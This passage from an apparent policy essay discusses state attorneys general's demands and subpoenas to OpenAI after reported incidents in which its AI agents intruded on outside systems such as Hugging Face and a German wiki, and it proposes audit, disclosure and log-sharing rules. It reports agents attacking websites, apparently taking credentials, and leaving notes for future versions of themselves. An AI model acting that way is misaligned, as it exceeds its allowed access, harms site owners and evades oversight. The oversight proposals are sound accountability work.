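On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states. In the letter, the State attorneys general (2026) only "ask" OpenAI to preserve potentially relevant material, though some news reports called it an order. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the letter covers any notes the agents left for future versions of themselves. Forkast notes that the attorneys general also warned that OpenAI could face sanctions if it failed to keep the records.

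Preserving records does not give anyone access to them. Investigators need a subpoena for that, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced one that requires OpenAI to produce records. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports another. The public and the owners of affected websites may still not see what OpenAI hands over.

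Another weakness is that officials have to know what to ask for. In their letter, the states first ask for everything related to the July intrusion. In early August the public had not heard of the German wiki, so a company that read the letter narrowly might have let its records of that episode expire. A broader request would cover all agent activity on outside systems, but it would be expensive and would mean storing more sensitive material. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack contain working methods of attack and, very probably, stolen credentials, so anyone who keeps them for years has to protect them throughout that time.

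### Opening the records to outsiders

An outside investigation is more convincing if the developer does not control its scope. OpenAI chose the dates for the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, supplied the data and could remove confidential details. A standing agreement could let investigators choose the dates and search the original logs. Developers could reasonably object that this would expose trade secrets and customers' data. The objection is weaker for internal tests, which seldom involve customers. Investigators could also search the records on the company's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did.

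In September, after the wiki report, OpenAI promised to set rules for disclosing misalignment. Its August plan mostly covered internal alerts. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under the plan, OpenAI will also decide who coordinates notices to affected parties "where appropriate", which leaves much to its judgement. A useful rule would specify what triggers a notice, who receives it and how soon.

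The main argument against a short deadline is that early accounts contain mistakes. Hugging Face had to correct what it had said about other people's involvement, even after weeks of work. A rule could deal with this by having the developer privately send the affected site's owner the relevant times and addresses within a day or two, marked as provisional, and publish a fuller account later. Strict rules could also discourage companies from auditing their runs, since a company that never does so has nothing to disclose. The rule would therefore have to require regular audits.

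A shared log format would make it faster to compare a website's logs with a developer's, provided the records had been kept. If both recorded the time in UTC to the second, the IP address, the source port and the page requested, a developer could search for a thousand suspicious requests at once. The format could also include a run number, so that the developer could go straight from a network connection to the run's transcript.

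Letting outsiders submit such searches could compromise privacy by revealing which websites a developer's customers visit. The developer could accept searches only from people who prove that they control the website, and answer "internal run", "customer" or "no match" without naming the customer. The site's owner would still have to trust the developer when the answer was "no match". An auditor could test the system by having some of the developer's staff send agents to a website the auditor controls, without telling the people who answer the searches. The auditor would then submit searches for those visits and for some invented ones.
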